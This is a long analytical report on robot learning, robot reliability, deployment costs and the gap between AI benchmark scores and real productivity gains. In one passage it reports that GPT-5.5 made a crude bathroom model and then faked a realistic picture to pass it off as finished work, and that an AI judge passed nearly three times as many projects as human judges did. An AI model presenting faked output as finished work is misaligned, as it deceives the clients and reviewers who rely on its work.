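Remote operators typically train a robot by repeating a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. Robots trained this way can be precise only to within 1 to 3 centimetres, according to Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes. Robots can improve on this with practice. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence released π\*0.6, which uses reinforcement learning, where the robot tries a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. π0.7 then learned from recordings of those practice runs.

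Goldberg proposes putting robots to work on narrow jobs now, using conventional engineering to make them reliable, and recording everything they do. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines collected 22 years of data in four years.

The gap has narrowed since his editorial, if recordings of people count. Generalist trained its GEN-1 model, released in April 2026, on more than half a million hours (about 57 years) of physical activity, all recorded from people wearing low-cost devices rather than from robots. The humanoid robot maker Figure is collecting data much faster. According to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), Figure adds about 35 minutes of human experience every second to a collection it calls Index. At that pace, it would match GEN-1's half a million hours in ten days and reach 100,000 years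 of data in about 48 years.

Goldberg would not count all of this data, because a robot needs video paired with its own motor commands. But once GEN-1 had learned from people, it needed only about an hour of robot data for each new job. The 100,000-year figure also measures how much text and imagery companies had available, which may be far more than a robot needs. Measuring how much robots improve as the data grow is a better way to judge the gap.

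### Can robots become dexterous without touch?

Brooks, whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, doubts that more video will help much. He points out that learning from raw data succeeded in speech recognition, image labelling and language only after engineers found good ways to capture and encode the signal. For speech and images, they did much of that work to send sound and pictures over long distances. Nobody has developed an equivalent way to record touch, send it and play it back.

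Touch carries a lot of information. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. This takes her seven seconds normally and about four times as long with her fingertips anaesthetised. She fumbles, fails to pick up a match from the table, and has to straighten the others before she can grasp one.

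This is good evidence that touch makes people faster and surer, but weaker evidence that a task requires touch, because she did light the match. However, she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, none of which a robot that learns only from video has.

Robots have since done more without touch than Brooks's essay suggested they would. π0.7 receives only camera images and joint positions, and its grippers are simple pincers, but it can peel vegetables, fold laundry and make espresso. Brooks had praised Holson's list of fifteen challenges that any eight-year-old could meet, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence published results from its own "Robot Olympics", in which it trained a model separately for each of several difficult tasks. By April, π0.7 could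 do some of these tasks without separate training, including making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out. Wrist cameras probably make up for some of the missing touch, since they show when a grip is slipping.

Generalist partly agrees with Brooks. It says remote operation produces slow, awkward movements because operators get no force feedback, and it collects data from people's own hands partly to avoid this. People using their own hands rely on touch to decide how to move, even if the device records only the movement. Brooks's case is therefore strongest for work that cameras can't see, such as feeling for a loose wire behind a wall plate.

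### What robots could do in 2026

Generalist tested its GEN-1 model on jobs the model had practised. On three of them, GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 64% for GEN-0, Generalist's model from five months earlier.

| Job | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

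GEN-1 was also faster. It folded a box in about 12 seconds, while GEN-0 and an early Physical Intelligence model each took about 34 seconds on identical boxes. Generalist showed long unbroken runs, including 1,800 blocks packed and 86 T-shirts folded in a row. By a standard statistical rule, 86 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and 1,800 with a rate of up to about 0.2%. Generalist says some other tasks it tried did not reach 99% success.

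Physical Intelligence tested whether one general model, π0.7, could match specialists. It performed about as well as versions of π\*0.6 that had each practised a single job, and it completed more laundry folds and boxes per hour. Ai and colleagues also tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, where it followed sequences of three to six instructions more successfully than the company's earlier models. They then had it fold T-shirts on a heavier type of arm, with no laundry data from that arm, and it did as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts.

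Figure ran the hardest test of robots in unfamiliar places. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running Helix 2.5, a model it released in September 2026. The robots had learned the three chores elsewhere, but Figure had collected no data in these homes, where the beds, towels and toys were new to them. Figure tested each chore 140 times and gave no partial credit. A robot failed if it put only 13 of 14 toys in the basket, ran out of time or needed a person to step in for safety.

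The robots made the bed in 94 trials, folded and put away four towels in 87, and tidied the toys in 56. Overall, they succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A model with the same design and the same training on the chores, but without Index, succeeded about 9% of the time. Figure changed only the human data, so the comparison is a fair test of what those data add. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 matched its predecessor's success rate with half the chore data, even though Figure had tested the older model in the same place it was trained. But the robots were slow. Folding four towels took more than five minutes in one of Figure's videos, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

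All-or-nothing scoring makes the robots look clumsier than they are, because small errors add up over a chore, as they do for computer-use agents. If each toy is an independent attempt, a 40% success rate with about 14 toys implies that the robot picks up each toy correctly about 94% of the time. The same calculation gives about 89% for each towel.

These results all come from the companies that built the robots, and two of the sharpest critics are rivals. Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. His company's model had succeeded in folding clothes in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%). Each attempt involved only one garment, whereas Figure's robots had to fold four towels and put them in a basket. At that rate, Sunday's model would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time, compared with Figure's 62% success rate. The garments,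 settings and rules differed, so the gap may not reflect the robots' skill alone.

Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid systems, drew a harsher conclusion. He takes generalisation to mean succeeding every time in a new place, so to him a 44% failure rate proves that robots can't learn to generalise by imitating people. That standard is too strict. Figure reports that the robots succeeded at least once in each of the 30 homes, which they would not have done if they had learned nothing transferable. The rise in their success rate from 9% to 56% shows that the human data helped. The results can't show whether more of the same data would raise the success rate to 99%.

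### How fast the failures are falling

Figure argues that more data will help, and it has tried to measure how much. It trained the same model on four amounts of Index data, each double the last. The model's error in predicting the next movement fell with every doubling, and Figure used the first three results to predict the fourth almost exactly. Language models improved in a similarly predictable way, which is why companies were willing to spend so much on training them. Figure has initially committed $3.5 billion to computing. But a smaller prediction error doesn't translate directly into more finished chores. A robot could copy human movements very closely and still drop a cup if its grip is wrong at one particular moment.

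The available success rates support very different timetables. Generalist cut its failure rate on three practised jobs from 36% to 1% in five months. If failures in unfamiliar homes fell as fast, Figure's robots would fail about 1% of the time by the spring of 2027. If failures halved once a year, the robots would reach that rate in early 2032. Either way, the rate would apply to only three chores, and the general physical labour that some forecasters expect from robots around 2030 includes many more tasks.

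Better reasoning might also speed up learning. According to *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, from GeekPark (极客公园), Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, can watch a person do something once for 3 to 12 seconds and then attempt it without any retraining. A robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush used a banana when researchers took the brush away. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan and tipped them into the bowl. GeekPark also reports that GPT-6 impressed some roboticists more by how it learned than by its speed or steadiness. Given a robot task it had not trained for, it tried a movement, looked at the result and corrected itself. If that ability carries over to skilled trades, robots won't need thousands of examples of every job, which would weaken the argument from the data gap.

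Forecasts by people in the industry differ just as widely. Scientific American reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called this "a few-years-away" problem in March 2025, while Brooks expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, and Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment. Laboratory results have since improved faster than Brooks expected, but his forecast is about profit, which depends on how often robots fail at work.

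### Why 90% can be far from enough

Suppose a robot folds a box every 12 seconds, as GEN-1 can, and never stops, so it folds 300 boxes an hour. Suppose also that after each failure, a person needs two minutes to clear the jam and restart the robot.

| Success per box | Failures per hour | Human time per robot-hour | Robots one person can look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 60 minutes | 1 |
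| 99% | 3 | 6 minutes | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 36 seconds | 100 |

At a 90% success rate, the robot needs a full-time minder, who could fold boxes instead. A company would save labour only if the robot folded much faster than the minder could. Going from 90% to 99% saves 54 minutes of human time for each hour the robot works, and going to 99.9% saves only about five more. For the expense claims, 90% was already enough to save most of an employee's time. Whether 90% is enough for a robot depends on how long a failure takes to fix compared with the time the robot saves.

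Figure's robots would be even harder for a household to rely on. If someone asked for all three chores every day and the failures were independent, the robots would finish them all about one day in six. The owner would have to check each room and finish any chores the robots hadn't.

Some failures do far more harm than a two-minute delay. A box is worth a few pence, and anyone can see when it is badly folded. If a robot wired 99% of sockets correctly, one in every hundred would have a fault behind the wall that might go unnoticed until it caused a fire. An electrician would have to test every socket, which takes time even when the wiring is right. Zhao pointed out that mistakes in homes are also more serious because of fragile objects, children and pets.

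Robots already in commercial use have to be very reliable. Goldberg reports that Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour. His figures of more than 100 million packages and 22 years of operation imply that each machine handles roughly 500 packages an hour, so three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4%. Even with that success rate, Ambi relies on people to step in.

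## How much physical work do robots do now, and at what cost?

Almost all robots that do paid work today are conventional industrial robots, which repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. Factories had 5 million of them in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Driverless taxis are a newer and much smaller group. General-purpose robots, including humanoids, could in principle take on most physical tasks but do very little work so far.

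### Industrial robots

An industrial robot is usually an arm bolted to the floor that welds, paints or moves parts. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and 59% of them were in China. The number in use has more than doubled in seven years, growing just over 10% a year. In the growth models with full automation, the number of machines can double in three years or less. The International Federation of Robotics expects much slower growth, with annual installations rising about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

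*Robots at Work* (2018), by the economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, gives the best-known estimate of how much industrial robots raised productivity. It compares industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and finds that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. That is a large effect for machines used mostly in car plants and a few other industries, but it is far too small to make growth explosive, because each robot did one job in a fixed place.

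### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi also does only one job, but on public streets. By spring 2025, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had about 1,500 cars and gave more than 250,000 paid rides a week, or about 24 a day per car. Remote staff advise the cars in unclear situations but don't steer them. *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026) points out that driverless trucks now operate on highways too.

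Robotaxis probably came before household robots because a car doesn't have to handle objects. Progress was slow for two decades, but Waymo gave about five times as many rides in spring 2025 as a year earlier. If other kinds of robot follow the same course, slow progress before the first useful product is weak evidence of how fast firms will adopt it.

### Where the humanoids went

*Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 70% went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. The other 30%, roughly 7,500 robots, went into real-world work. By comparison, factories install about 300,000 industrial robots in six months.

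Other firms count differently. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 at just over 22,000, with 13% going to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots in all. Smart Analytics Global, quoted in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, says that industrial and commercial uses took more than 70%. The firms may disagree about what counts as commercial, since a robot that greets visitors in a showroom could be counted either way. By both IDC's and Counterpoint's figures, most humanoids don't yet do work that would show up in a factory's output.

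### Humanoids at work

Agility Robotics, a US company that listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026, makes a humanoid robot called Digit that carries plastic storage boxes, called totes, between shelves and conveyors. In a Securities and Exchange Commission filing made before the listing, Agility says that Digit moved about 25,000 totes at plants owned by the parts maker Schaeffler, with roughly 98% accuracy. Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at a GXO Logistics warehouse in Georgia, which Sellers calls a small volume for a large distribution centre.

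Agility's robot Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites in nearly three years, about as many as eleven full-time employees would work in that time. But Agility hasn't published how many totes Digit moves in an hour, Rojas notes in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how many workers it replaced. Agility had about $1.8 million in revenue in 2025 and an operating loss of close to $140 million, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026).

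Agility has $300 million in orders for 1,000 of its next model, Digit 5, on three-year contracts. Black sees a mismatch between the $100,000 a year that each robot will bring in and the $125,000 that the materials for the current model cost. Over three years, though, each robot would bring in $300,000, so the cost of materials alone wouldn't make the business unprofitable. But Abdullahi (2026), in *Agility’s New Digit 5 Robot Has $300M in Orders*, found in the company's filings that the orders depend on Digit 5 meeting technical targets and that most of their value comes from one customer. Safety barriers limit how many of today's humanoids fit in a warehouse. Agility designed Digit 5 to work without barriers, and to put down its load and squat if it meets a hazard it can't interpret.

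For eleven months, BMW's plant in South Carolina used robots from Figure, the company whose Helix 2.5 model did chores in rented homes. The robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for more than 30,000 cars and ran for more than 1,250 hours, fewer than one full-time employee would work in eleven months. 虎嗅's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives Figure's targets as 84 seconds per cycle, more than 99% of parts placed correctly, and no human interventions during a shift. On average, the robots loaded about three parts every two and a half minutes. If a cycle covered the three parts for one car, that is a little over half their target pace, although they may have spent some of the time waiting for the production line.

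Figure's robots are still on trial at the plant, where they now move components from containers into trolleys. In August 2026 Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics executive, said that the robots were "still slower than humans" but that development was moving quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

Robots without legs do some of the same kinds of work, with people helping remotely. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes two companies that use its models. Weave's robots fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote staff step in when a fold goes wrong. Adding Weave's own recordings to the model's training halved how often staff had to step in. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, people helped for about 17 minutes of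 an eight-hour shift. One remote worker could then cover up to 28 robots if the calls for help never overlapped, and fewer in practice.

### Chinese factories and sorting centres

China makes most of the world's humanoids, with estimates of its share ranging from 82% to 97%. The most detailed record of robots improving on the job comes from a China Post sorting centre in Shenzhen, where robots made by Robot Era (星动纪元) move parcels onto a conveyor. They had handled about 600 parcels an hour in the company's laboratory but managed only about 100 at first in the centre, where the light was dim, the packaging was reflective and the parcels had odd shapes. Engineers moved in from November 2025, training the model by day and watching the robots by night. The robots handled about 900 parcels an hour by March and about 1,200 by late May. People there average just over 1,000, and the best reach about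 1,200.

Robot Era makes a more modest claim in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), giving 1,200 an hour as the maximum and overall efficiency as more than 85% of a person's. Even by that figure, the robots went from about a tenth of human speed to near parity in six months. 虎嗅 points out that the cost should also include the engineers' time. A company could spread that expense over hundreds of robots doing the same job, but with only six, the cost per robot would be high.

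Robots can already work faster than people at some narrow jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that the G2 robot cut holes for screws in aluminium seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker. The G2's maker says the robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at an electronics manufacturer, or one every 12.6 seconds.

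Clothing is harder because fabric slips and stretches. Aitu, a Chinese sewing-technology company, makes a wheeled robot that picks up cut pieces of cloth and lays them in sewing machines. In a demonstration in May 2026 it took ten seconds just to bring a piece to the table. Zhang Hanwen, who runs Aitu, told the Chinese press in June that the robot worked at 20–30% of a person's efficiency. In July Aitu estimated that "at the current level of efficiency" the robot could pay for itself in about 18 months.

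### The cost of an hour's work

To compare a robot with a worker, add up what the robot costs per hour and divide by its speed relative to a person. The result is its cost per human-equivalent hour, the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour:

cost per human-equivalent hour = (price ÷ hours worked + upkeep + supervision) ÷ speed

For example, a robot that costs $30,000 and lasts 12,000 hours costs $2.50 an hour before upkeep and supervision. The $30,000 price is close to the $29,600 average for humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, though most of those weren't bought for factory work. Assuming $2 an hour for upkeep and $6 for supervision (one $30-an-hour employee shared between five robots), the total is $10.50 an hour. At 30% of human speed, the robot costs $35 for the work a person does in an hour, and at 90% it costs about $12.

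The table starts from the slow robot and changes one thing at a time, except in the last row.

| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None (30% of human speed) | $35 |
| Upkeep costs half as much | $32 |
| The robot itself is free | $27 |
| One person supervises ten robots instead of five | $25 |
| The robot works at 60% of human speed | $17.50 |
| The robot works at 90% of human speed | $12 |
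| 90% of human speed, and one person supervises ten | $8 |

Speed matters most because the cost of each task is the robot's hourly cost divided by the number of tasks it completes in an hour. Supervision comes next, since it makes up more than half of that hourly cost. Even if the robot itself were free, using it would cost almost as much as the US warehouse worker in Agility's comparison, who costs $30.50 an hour with benefits. Cheaper hardware would therefore do little for the economic case until robots get faster and need less supervision.

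Hardware matters more when the robot is expensive. Agility puts the price of a Digit at about $200,000, plus $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, which comes to $400,000 over five years. If Digit works 120 hours a week, as Agility assumes, it costs about $13 an hour before supervision. With the same $6 for supervision, it would have to work at 62% of human speed to match the human worker's cost of $30.50 an hour. Rojas reports that it currently takes about two humanoids to do one person's work. At half human speed, Digit would cost $38 for the work a person does in an hour.

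Customers can also lease a Digit for about $8,500 a month. Rojas calculates that this comes to $17 an hour if the robot works two ten-hour shifts six days a week, but $51 if it works only 40 hours a week, and puts the break-even point at about 68 hours a week. Other estimates are much lower. The consultancy Roland Berger estimates $2 an hour, excluding the cost of buying or leasing the robot, and JPMorgan estimates $10–12.

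Agility also tells investors that a purchased Digit pays for itself in about 1.1 years, based on a $200,000 price and roughly $190,000 a year in wages saved by running the robot 120 hours a week. With installation and yearly upkeep included, payback takes 1.4 years. If the robot also works at half a person's speed, payback takes about three and a half years of its expected five-year life.

Aitu's two claims need the same kind of check. Suppose a garment worker costs $5 an hour and the robot runs 6,000 hours a year. At a quarter of a person's speed, the robot would do 2,250 hours' worth of work in 18 months and save about $11,000. The robot, installation, upkeep and supervision would together have to cost less than that. At the average humanoid price of $29,600, the robot would need to work at about two-thirds of human speed to pay for itself in that time, even with no other costs.

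Both claims could still be true at a workstation where the sewing machine sets the pace. If the machine takes a minute to sew a collar, a robot that needs 40 seconds to prepare the next piece keeps up as well as a person who needs ten. That works only if the factory had one worker at each machine. Replacing a worker who looks after four machines would take several robots. So an 18-month payback is believable for some stations, but hard to believe for garment work in general. Aitu's 97% success rate at separating layers of cloth applies to only one kind of fabric and one product, and Zhang expects full replacement of garment workers to take at least ten years.

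### The case for simpler machines

Ben Armstrong, who directs the Industrial Performance Center at MIT, told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Simpler equipment can do many repetitive jobs for less, and car plants have already automated a great deal. Several manufacturers seem to agree at least partly. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, Renault has a robot without a head, and Aitu chose wheels over feet. Firms also buy far more simple machines than humanoids. IFR counts almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, of which 117,000 moved goods.

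The argument for giving robots a human shape is that workplaces are already built for people. A humanoid could climb the same steps and use the same shelves as a person, and change jobs when demand changed. This would help small firms most, because they can't afford to rebuild a shop or kitchen around a machine. Humanoids haven't yet shown that they can do this. Each deployment Sellers describes covers one task in one controlled area, and a fixed arm or wheeled cart usually does that kind of work more cheaply.

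For the growth forecasts, a robot's body matters less than whether the robot can learn new jobs cheaply. A wheeled robot that could learn a new job in an afternoon would speed up automation as well as a humanoid could.

### Forecasts and plans

The research firm Gartner predicted in January 2026 that, through 2028, fewer than 100 companies would move humanoid robots beyond experiments and fewer than 20 would use them in production in factories and supply chains. It expects purpose-built wheeled robots to do better in busy warehouses for now.

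Manufacturers have much bigger plans. Tesla began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in California in late 2026, and Elon Musk said production would take at least a year to reach 20,000 a week, or about a million a year. Sales to other companies would start around the end of 2027. Agility has built a factory for 10,000 robots a year. In China, the car maker BYD planned to put more than 20,000 of its own humanoids into its plants in 2026, according to 潮新闻.

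Gartner's forecast and these plans could both be right, since Gartner counts companies and the makers count robots. A few firms like BYD could buy tens of thousands of robots while most others wait. But the plans face obstacles that better AI models won't remove quickly. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) expects no US company to reach mass production before the end of 2028, because US companies depend on China for motors, batteries and rare earths. Since July 2026, US regulators have also refused new approvals for most foreign-made mobile robots, though models already approved can stay on sale. Some makers expect a slow start too. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, told Xinhua that firms would spend 2026 to 2028 testing robots on single processes, and would start using them on several processes together between 2028 and 2030.

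IDC expects annual humanoid shipments to pass 750,000 by 2030. If each of those robots worked 6,000 hours a year at 90% of human speed, they would do the work of about 2 million full-time employees. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so a year's production would add about 0.06% to the workforce. Even if production doubled every year after 2030, humanoids wouldn't do a tenth as much work as people until about 2037.

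## Why do benchmark scores not turn into equal gains in labour productivity?

Robots will add little to the workforce before 2030, so any recent gain in labour productivity from AI has come almost entirely from cognitive work. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat experienced professionals on 85% of the tasks in GDPval, a test based on real office work. But surveys in 2023 and 2024 found that AI saved workers a few percent of their time, and a large Danish study found no effect on pay or hours.

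### Two tests of paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is designed to cover computer work that earns a lot of money. It includes 44 mostly digital occupations, chosen for having the highest total earnings in each of the nine sectors that individually produce more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours. Another expert compares the model's work with a person's, without being told which is which.

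In autumn 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. The top score had reached 74% by February 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% in April. OpenAI left GDPval out of the scores it published with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reruns the tasks and rates models with the Elo system used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 led in November with 1,866 points, 266 more than the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. By the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer its work to the reference model's about 82% of the time. The ranking includes no human work, so it can't show how far the newest models have passed professionals.

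*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and a few took more than 100. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must return finished work. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept it in place of the freelancer's version. The test leaves out physical work, such as local photography, and anything that requires talking to the client.

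In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% (38 of 240), Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5 in July. That figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

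Part of the rise came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that agents in the first round had one hour per project and little suitable software. The latest agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft. The 2.5% score probably understated what models could do in 2025, so they improved less than the sixfold rise suggests.

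GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on one test and 6.3% on the other. Both consist entirely of computer work, so a better robot would not have closed the gap. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes such differences to the instructions, which are detailed in GDPval and often vague in real freelance briefs. An experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues supports this explanation. When they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

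The kind of work probably matters at least as much. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give the agent all the information it needs and little else. But GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual work, such as videos and 3D models. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* examined failed projects from the early rounds and found that 46% had amateurish results and 36% were incomplete. Neither test includes the meetings, office politics and half-remembered decisions that surround most office jobs, so an average of the two scores wouldn't describe office work either.

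### From a score to hours saved

A high benchmark score leads to time savings only if people can trust the AI's work, and checking that work can take a while. For one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom with no textures, then used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of the room. A client would have to open the model to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge to save money on marking, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did.

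Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much checking matters. As with the expense claims, an expert reviews each draft and redoes the failures by hand, which takes on average

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time to review its draft, w is the chance that the draft is good enough, and H is the time to do the task by hand. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. GPT-5 wrote drafts 90 times faster than an expert could, but only 39% were good enough. The whole process took about 360 minutes, so the expert worked 1.12 times as fast as by hand.

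With GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% and the same times, the total falls to about 175 minutes, and the expert works 2.3 times as fast. Even a model that never failed would raise this only to about 3.6 times, because the review would still take almost two hours. The estimate slightly understates AI's gains, since managers often review people's work too. But it ignores rare disasters, and experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

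On whole projects, the time spent checking an agent's work can cancel the gain. Suppose a project takes 11.5 hours by hand, and a client needs an hour to check the agent's version and has to redo it by hand if the agent failed. The agent then saves time only if it succeeds more than 8.7% of the time (1/11.5). GPT-5.5, which succeeds 6.3% of the time, would lose the client time. Fable 5, at 15.8%, would save about 7%, and an agent that succeeded half the time would save 41%. Scores on this test could therefore have tripled from 2.5% without saving this client any time.

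Limited adoption shrinks the gain further. In a late 2024 survey of American workers by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, users of generative AI reported that it saved them 5.4% of their working hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. But users accounted for only about a quarter of all hours worked, so the saving across all workers was 1.4% (5.4% × 0.26). Output per hour would rise by that much only if people spent all the freed time on equally productive work. If half of it went on longer breaks or unproductive work, the gain would be 0.7%.

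The same steps can convert a GDPval score into an estimated gain for the economy. Workers in the test's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly 28% of US wages, and at least 60% of the tasks in each occupation are digital. The last three assumptions in the table are guesses to show how the steps combine.

| Step | Assumption | Working time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | GPT-5.5 drafts the work, and an expert reviews it and redoes failures | 57% of the time on each task |
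| Share of work covered | 28% of wages, of which 60% is digital | 9.5% of all work |
| Real conditions | Half of that work is as well specified as the test | 4.8% |
| Adoption | Half of the people who could use the model do | 2.4% |
| Use of freed time | Half of the saved time goes into extra output | 1.2% |

So a score of 85% could mean about 1.2% more output. The physical interface matters only at the second step, which excludes work outside these occupations and non-digital tasks within them. That step makes the largest cut in the table, but if AI covered all work and the other steps stayed the same, the final gain would still be only 7%.

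### What happened at work

The best-known trial tested AI tools that are now out of date. Between February and June 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to choose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but thought it had made them faster.

METR started a second trial that August with newer tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why its results were unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't accurately time those who ran several agents at once.

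METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial now worked 18% faster with AI (plausible range 38% faster to 9% slower) and that new recruits worked 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticises posts that advertised the 18% as a firm result. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), TFD reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The true effect was probably larger, because the people who refused to work without AI probably gain the most from it.

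METR has since compared two models in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). People had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The trial doesn't show how either group compares with people working without AI, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure. But it suggests that a better model can nearly halve the time a task takes, even before anyone reorganises their work.

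People seem to spend some of the time AI saves them on less valuable work. For example, someone might use AI to build a dashboard that is worth an hour of work but not a week. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. But these are workers' own estimates, and the developers in the first trial misjudged whether AI was helping them at all.

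*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence on how AI affects a whole company's output. It uses records of 300 million work events, such as code updates and meetings, from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Developers became more productive at coding, but the firms' software output rose by less. Code review became the bottleneck after firms adopted AI agents, as reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of updates needed revising.

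AI developers may be getting the largest gains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

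Even at AI companies, much of the gain in code output does not carry over to research output. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates from this that researchers' total output more than doubled, if the new code is as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, but nobody in the debate assumes that eight times the code means eight times the research output.

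In the most careful large study outside software, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI could affect, such as accounting and teaching, and their answers were linked to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average changes of more than 1%. Employers might still have gained without raising pay. The study is also out of date as a measure of AI in 2026, because the chatbots of 2024 could do far less than today's agents.

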